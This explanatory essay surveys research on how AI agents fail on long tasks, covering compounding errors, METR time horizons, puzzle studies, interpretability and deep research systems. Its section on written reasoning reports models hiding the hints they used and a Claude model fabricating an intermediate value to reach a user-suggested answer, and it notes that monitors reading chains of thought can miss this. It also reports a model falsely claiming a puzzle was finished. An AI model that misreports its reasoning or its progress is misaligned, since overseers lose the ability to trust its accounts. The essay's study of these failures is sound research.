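| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete a chain of steps about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, such an improvement, from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, raises the score by less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

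### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula assumes that an error is final. If an agent instead errs at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in the error rate. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, since repairs take extra steps and can go wrong too.

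How errors add up depends heavily on whether they leave a visible sign. A typo in the booking program makes a test fail at once, while the fault in the reminder emails stays hidden until somebody looks. Some models miss even obvious signs. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a puzzle that takes at least 127 moves. The model broke the rules on its 23rd move, made 40 more moves, and then reported that it had finished.

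Stronger models recover better from their mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares failed runs of an old version of GPT-4 with those of a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed.

### One half-life for every task

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the minutes a human expert would need. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If it stays constant, success falls with task length t in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

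S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought a good fit would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, as in every row of the table above. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

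Later models fit a constant hazard less well. In May 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, a ratio of about 0.13, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Under a constant hazard, the ratio would be 0.32 and the 50% horizon only 4.7 hours. The estimates are very uncertain (METR's interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours), but all six models that Metavert lists have ratios below 0.32, from 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

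Part of the gap in older figures came from a setting in METR's fitting procedure. The setting made the curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR corrected it in March 2026, so it can't account for the ratio in May.

Hamilton (2026) had already refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which lets the hazard change:

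S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ)

The constant c sets the scale. If κ is 1, this is Ord's model, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as t grows. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. If κ is 0.6, the ratio between the two horizons is about 0.15, close to METR's. The result reassured Hamilton because it seemed to show that agents get better as a task goes on.

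This persuaded Ord to give up the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. Ord also pointed out that the data provide little evidence about very reliable work. The Weibull curve fits about as well as the log-logistic curve that METR uses, but it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard can also appear when no agent becomes more reliable as it works, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and averaging over them changes the shape of the curve. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

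Suppose that 60% of tasks are easy for a certain agent, which has a half-life of 48 hours on them, and that 40% are hard, with a half-life of 1.6 hours. Its success rates would be:

| | Tasks of 1.5 hours | Tasks of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 98% | 84% |
| Hard tasks | 52% | 0.6% |
| All tasks | 80% | 51% |

The bottom row nearly reproduces METR's two figures, even though each task has a constant hazard. Success holds up at 12 hours because almost all the tasks the agent completes at that length are easy.

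METR's repeated runs show that a model's chance of success differs from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

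Researchers disagree about how much this variation changes the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a separate difficulty for each task and found that the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task was about a tenth of that for a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own. That analysis separated tasks that people had timed from tasks whose length an expert had guessed.

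Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out what the curve can establish. METR's log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is again the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Putting S = 0.8 into it gives an 80% horizon of 4^(−1/β) times h. Whenever this ratio is a quarter or less, β is at most 1, and Zhao shows that a mixture of constant hazards can then reproduce the entire curve. METR's ratio of one eighth corresponds to a β of two thirds. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard that falls during each task, or one that rises. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that agents improve as they go on. METR's ratio rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still have its own.

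The curve doesn't show that long tasks fail through a chain of steps. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton explains the data about as well by treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. Human minutes also measure difficulty unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, though it rises steadily at most other lengths. This finding is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per human minute.

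### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so comparing long ones with short ones means comparing different tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem with puzzles, because they can make the same puzzle longer without changing its rules.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. A program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an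 actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves, and fell to about zero on larger puzzles. In River Crossing they mostly failed from three pairs upward, although the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, though most had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

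The sudden drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. A solver that is right on 99% of moves would succeed on 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the solver's accuracy per move stayed the same.

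Within days, Lawsen (2025) responded with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen was most clearly right about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which nobody can solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that with a boat for k people, a solution exists only if k is at least four or there are no more than 2k − 1 pairs, so a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across.

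The argument about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen concedes. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but it can't explain an illegal move in the middle of a list.

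Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. So the models could produce a method that works at any size, but they could have memorized it in training, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and defended the rest. They reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before any limit. They also answered the suggestion that random choice of tokens caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose its most probable token, and with random sampling it solved 18.2% of those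 puzzles. This shows that randomness was not the main cause. A model can make mistakes without it because its most probable token may be wrong.

On tools, they replied that a mathematics teacher who sets an integral already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands it. This argument is reasonable for studying what a model can do without tools, but it is less relevant to long tasks, where agents can normally run code.

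A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the early failures. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles, half its runs should get past 400 moves at that rate, so failing around the 40th move of an eight-disk puzzle is far too soon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. Something about the larger puzzles must have made their early moves harder, but pⁿ assumes the same success rate for every move.

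### When the plan is supplied

To measure execution on its own, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. At each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, only partly because longer text is harder to handle. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes than they did with a clean record of the same length. This effect persisted in larger models. Models learn to continue text plausibly, so a record full of errors may make further errors more likely.

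Models that reasoned through each turn before answering, however, were largely unaffected by earlier errors and could also handle many more steps in a single turn. The effect of past errors is therefore not inherent to language models. Where it does occur, the steps aren't independent, so the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks.

Zhao found a similar effect without planting errors. In each problem, the model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and continues down the lists. Zhao built 100 problems with 48 steps and made a short version of each from its first 24. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short versions, but in only 573 of 800 on the full problems. With gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in 96-step problems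 than in 48-step ones.

Most of the loss for Qwen came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to that of a short task. These are small models and the task isn't agentic, so the effects may differ in size for a coding agent. But the experiments show that the first hour of a long task can be harder than a one-hour task, which is a reason not to read METR's curve as a record of how agents fail over time.

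In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi, labelling ten disks in random order so that a model couldn't recite a memorised list of moves. They asked for the opening moves of the solution, and accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. The collapse followed the curve they had derived for small random errors building up, and they argue that it was not a failure of reasoning. This fit doesn't rule out other causes, but accuracy declined along the same kind of curve in a second task, where the prompt included the full method.

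### A million correct moves

Splitting the work should help if execution fails because small errors build up and a long record makes each step harder. Meyerson and colleagues tested this on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even at 99.9999% accuracy per move, a single run would complete it only about 35% of the time. Their system made every move correctly (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

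They gave each move to a separate agent, which saw the current position and the strategy but not the long history. They sampled several answers for each move and accepted one as soon as it was k votes ahead of any other. They also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as being far too long, because they assumed these were more likely to be wrong.

Voting is powerful because its benefit grows exponentially with k. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The chance of accepting the wrong move is then

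1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

When p is 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is still only 34%, but a lead of four votes raises it to 99%.

The calculation assumes that errors occur at random. If most agents make the same mistake at a certain position, voting will confirm it. This is a realistic worry, because the errors on Google's exam of easy questions clustered on particular items. The method also needs steps that are small, known in advance and easy to compare. In the Tower of Hanoi, a position fits on one line, and it is easy to check whether two answers match. Two agents repairing the booking program might write different code that works equally well, and neither could choose an edit without knowing what earlier edits had revealed.

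Isolation also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) points out that giving a model only the current position prevents old errors in the text from causing new ones. But an agent that never sees the history can't notice that an earlier move was wrong, so the system depends on catching every mistake as it happens.

### Execution and planning

Newer models still have this problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems built from artificial circuits, whose depth sets how many dependent steps a solution takes. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at depth 127. At depth 255, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Opus 4.8 solved none, even with high reasoning effort. Accuracy on deep problems was far higher when the models could write and run code. In one test it was 88%, counting failed requests as wrong.

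Success rates decline in different ways as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs, covering 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, success fell by a roughly constant factor with each added step, as pⁿ predicts. In the other eight, it stayed level and then dropped sharply at a certain length, a pattern more typical of strong models. A constant error rate per step wouldn't produce such a sudden drop. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, attributes similar drops on the Tower of Hanoi to models losing track of the position once a solution becomes too long.

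For tasks with a known procedure, the evidence points mainly to unreliable execution. Models fail even when given the method, but they recover when someone splits the work or lets them run a program. Neither remedy would help a model that didn't understand the procedure. People writing out a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and few would conclude that they couldn't reason. Still, following a rule consistently is arguably part of reasoning. A model that knows a rule but breaks it at the 40th move has a real weakness, whether or not it counts as a failure of reasoning.

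River Crossing fits this account less well. Eleven moves are too few for small slips to add up, and the solver has to search for a sequence that never leaves an actor with the wrong agent. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of the larger puzzles in training, in which case the failure would have more to do with pattern matching than with accumulated errors. They tested models from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

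The million-move result is also limited, because every agent in that system received the strategy. A system could execute a million steps perfectly without being able to plan, which means working out which steps to take when nobody has supplied them. Voting removes small errors, but it doesn't fix a bad plan, because every step in a bad plan can be correct.

Researchers have to test planning separately, with problems where the model must find the solution itself. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro did well at rearranging stacks of blocks. It still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle as an abstract problem about graphs, so it probably wasn't only recalling familiar block puzzles. But the puzzle has an exact goal and a fixed set of legal moves. On a research project, the agent may have to work out for itself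 what it could try next and what result would justify stopping.

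## Evidence from inside the models

A model that solves a disguised block puzzle may have planned its moves or used an unanticipated shortcut, and the answer looks the same either way. Some researchers therefore study a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. They look for activations that represent something in the problem, change them, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

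### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any enemy discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves, using 20 million games of random legal play. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the names of squares and never saw a board. After training, the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained after all games with one of the four possible opening moves had been removed from the data.

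To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that classifies each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. The probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model.

This doesn't yet show that Othello-GPT uses a board. The moves determine the position, so the probe might do part of the reconstruction itself. A model can also contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. Li and colleagues therefore kept the list of moves the same but altered the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then let the model continue. If the model relied on its internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

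After the change, the model's predictions mostly matched the altered boards. They contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions measured against the same boards. On positions that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain by resemblance to games in the training data.

Failing to find a representation is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, and it got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy from seven language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and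 Qwen2.5. So a network trained only on form can build and use a model of what the text describes, at least when the rules are few and exact.

### Unwritten steps in Claude

Researchers can't list everything a chatbot might represent, as they can the possible states of an Othello square. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a substitute for part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute computes with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers traced how the active features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested their conclusions by changing activations in Claude itself.

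The researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised as a phrase or worked out by first identifying Texas. Tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The two-step inference and the shortcut both contributed to the answer, so a model may both reason and match patterns, even on a single question.

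Haiku also planned ahead when it wrote rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a word they chose at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

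A model's account of its own method can be wrong, however. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, then combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

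These are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's computation.

### Larger models and more steps

In July 2026 Anthropic published similar experiments on larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change in a given layer's activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. They could then read off words the model was disposed to write but had not written, and swap one for another.

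To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal first. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacements like this produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

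Exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. The comparison was a check on whether the activations for "ant" already include something of "6", in which case exchanging the animals would simply insert the answer.

A slightly longer chain appeared when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, became prominent in successively later layers. Changing activations in those layers confirmed that the model was using these numbers.

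The same experiments also show that models do much of their work without these unwritten words. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 named a Spanish-language author when asked for one, and a French author after the researchers replaced the unwritten word "Spanish" with "French". But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement. Suppressing the ten most active words at each position barely affected simple classification, while two-step reasoning fell to near zero in the most severe version. Routine prediction and multi-step inference therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

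The method identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the representations it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. A failed exchange could mean the model didn't take the expected step or the researchers changed the wrong thing.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

Suppressing the unwritten words hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written text held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. This fits the theory that a transformer can use its own text as working memory, but it doesn't show that the text is a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

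*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues could compare the two directly in a few cases. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it really did compute the root of 64. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as if it had calculated it.

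Most tests of faithfulness measure only behaviour. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two influential tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues in prompts and found that models would follow a cue, then justify the answer on other grounds in their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer.

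Reasoning models do better on such tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without the extra training, but the experiment used only one kind of hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found that reasoning models still often use a hint without mentioning it.

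These failures can also occur when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. The earlier questions may have been so easy that the models worked out the answers internally and wrote little more than justifications, so *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) used problems that four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. On a difficult medical diagnosis, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. Chains of thought are still useful for supervising agents, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read them did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions.

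### Training on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether the written steps need to make sense at all. They trained small models, of about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a correct path and a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the search record from a different maze.

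The table shows the percentage of mazes that each model solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Without loops, long corridors | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Training on search records helped even when the records described the wrong maze. Models trained on these swapped records never wrote a valid search, but they did about as well as models trained on the correct records, or better. A model trained on loop-free mazes without records solved only 10.0% of new ones.

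Reinforcement learning improved the solutions without reliably improving the searches. When Valmeekam and colleagues took the model in the third row that had learned from correct records and trained it further with GRPO, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. Over the same period, the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the matching model trained on mazes without loops, that share rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. (Their standard is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a record that may run to thousands of tokens.)

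*Position* (2025), a related essay, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the pattern means. Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped records did worse at first than models trained on either kind alone, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that each extra token lets the network do more computation, so a model could solve one maze in its activations while writing about another.

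The experiment is good evidence that intermediate text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, which start from ordinary language and have to solve many kinds of problem. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on the mazes, but the task was the same. An agent repairing the booking program also reads its own notes to decide which file to open. If those notes were about a different program, it would presumably open the wrong file.

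### What models can do without writing

The *Think Fast* task suite measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought. It has 37 sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic and chess to computer code, and 31 of them have single-token answers. Researchers estimate how long each question would take a person and use those estimates to calculate a model's 50% time horizon for immediate answers, which was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

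In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the suite with its reasoning turned off. It solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of a set of abstract puzzles, up from 1%. It also correctly answered every question in a set that required up to ten successive lookups, but it solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard questions to estimate its horizon well. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gave 2.5 hours, but the 95% interval started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with questions that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

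The assumption strongly affects the result. With three imaginary sets of 4, 8 and 16 hours instead of ten, the estimate was 43 minutes and the interval extended to about five hours. One critic objected that Astra might well solve some questions of two to four hours, judging by its results on the longest real ones. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered gave an estimate of 9 minutes, which is probably too low. All of these estimates are above GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, but GPT-5.5's interval reached 62 minutes. The higher raw scores are therefore better evidence of progress than any particular horizon.

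Even meaningless text helped on some tasks. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. This makes it more plausible that the swapped search records helped partly by letting the network do more computation.

Astra is a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, so these scores alone can't show whether the ability came from pre-training or from reinforcement learning. But Othello-GPT learned from prediction alone to track a board that it never wrote down, and base models can often solve the problems that reinforcement learning later trains them to solve reliably. Pre-training can therefore produce some multi-step inference on its own, which written reasoning and reinforcement learning build on, so the contrast between a language model that guesses and a reasoning model that thinks is too sharp.

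### Plans that outlast a sentence

Astra's horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, so a figure of 19 minutes doesn't mean it can silently plan for 19 minutes. The longest plan traced in either Anthropic study covers one line of verse.

An agent working on the booking program for several hours could in principle hold part of a plan in its activations, since later tokens can draw on activations from earlier ones. But this works only while the earlier text stays in the context window. When the scaffold replaces the record with a summary, the old activations are lost too. The agent then continues from the summary and its files, so any plan that survives has to exist at least partly as text.

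Researchers would have to repeat the rhyme experiment on a much larger scale to show that an internal plan guides such work. They might find a representation of the reminder emails while the agent was still correcting the time-zone conversion, suppress it, and see whether the agent left out the emails forty turns later. The existing experiments are strong evidence that models compute and use unwritten steps within a single answer, but they do not yet explain how an agent stays on task over a day's work.

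## Deep research systems: how they work and how they are tested

A deep research system may read far more in one run than its context window can hold, so it has to keep its plan as text until it finishes the report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, explains how one commercial product does this. Glasseek is one of the easiest open systems to study because Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) released its training data, code and model weights in *Glasseek*.

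### One run, from question to report

Suppose the owner of the booking program asks a deep research system whether reminders reduce missed appointments. The system might first ask what kind of business this is and whether text messages count as reminders, because the answers affect what it should look for. It then makes a plan, perhaps to find trials of reminders first and then check whether their timing matters.

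The agent then searches and reads in a loop. The instructions in *ContextPilot* (2026) tell an agent to send several short queries at once, trying different names, dates and readings of the question. It then opens the most promising pages with a precise goal for each, and repeats both steps until it has enough evidence. Anthropic's agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so the company told them to start broad and narrow down.

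The system might find a claim on a clinic's website that reminders halved its missed appointments, and a trial showing a much smaller effect. It should record each claim and its source, detect the conflict, and look for a reason. If the clinic also began charging for missed appointments at the same time, the trial is better evidence, but the system would find out about the charge only by searching again. When it has enough evidence, it writes the report and attaches sources. In Anthropic's product, a separate agent attaches the sources by going through the report and the documents to find the passages to cite.

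Repeated searching helps on hard questions. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) tested an open program that wrote one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got none of 60 questions right. They then made it split each question into parts, search again based on what it had found, and put its answer in a fixed format. The new version got only six questions right (10%), but the two commercial systems they tested, from Anthropic and Google, got none.

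### Keeping a long run together

The simplest way to deal with a full context window is to summarise. When the text in a Glasseek run passes a set length, the model writes a summary of everything so far and continues from that. ContextPilot's agent can delete, shorten or summarise particular messages, but not the user's original question.

A summary of the reminder research might keep a trial's main figure but drop the fact that it applied only to new patients. Notes stored outside the context window reduce this risk. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer, experimental feature for its coding agent. The model keeps notes across windows and can also search earlier windows, so it can recover a test result that it never wrote down. Research agents have much the same problem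 of losing details.

Another way is to divide the reading among sub-agents, each with its own context window. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent gives each sub-agent a task, and the sub-agents search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to send out more. On Anthropic's own research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the work and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

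The group also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The 90.2% gain therefore includes the benefit of using more tokens as well as the benefit of dividing the work. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems do well mainly because they use more tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance.

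Later models seem to gain less from using multiple agents. R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 88.5% in a multi-agent version. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and 93.3%. However, this is a different test, and a single agent that already answers 88% of the questions leaves little room for improvement.

Sub-agents also need good instructions. When the lead agent told several of them to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query. In the system Anthropic described, the lead agent also had to wait for each batch to finish and couldn't redirect a sub-agent that had gone wrong.

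### How developers train them

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its 2025 product on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, with a browser and Python as tools. Glasseek's documentation gives a more detailed example of such training.

Pang and colleagues first need questions that are hard to answer but have one checkable answer, so they start from the answer. An agent picks an obscure target, such as an entry in an archive, and collects clues about it. Each clue must fit at least a minimum number of candidates, so that no single clue identifies the target, but only the target may fit every clue. They also add distracting clues that fit even more candidates. Then they replace names inside the clues with descriptions. For instance, "Lyon" might become "a French city with two rivers and a silk museum".

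One checking agent looks for a different target that also fits the question, and another tries to solve the question from scratch. If a solver succeeds in only a few turns of tool use, the system weakens the clue that was too easy to search for.

During reinforcement learning, summaries create a complication. Each one splits a run into pieces, and the agent wrote each piece with different text in view. Pang and colleagues keep those texts on record and use them when they update the model. They also adjust how much each piece counts. If the whole run has advantage A (its reward relative to other runs on the same question), piece k gets

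A_k = (L_k / L) × A

where L_k is the number of tokens in that piece that count towards training, and L is the total for the run. Suppose a run of 12,000 tokens has one piece of 9,000 and another of 3,000. Averaging over each piece separately would make every token in the short piece count three times as much as one in the long piece, and would give extra weight to runs with more summaries. With the adjustment, every token has a weight of 1/12,000.

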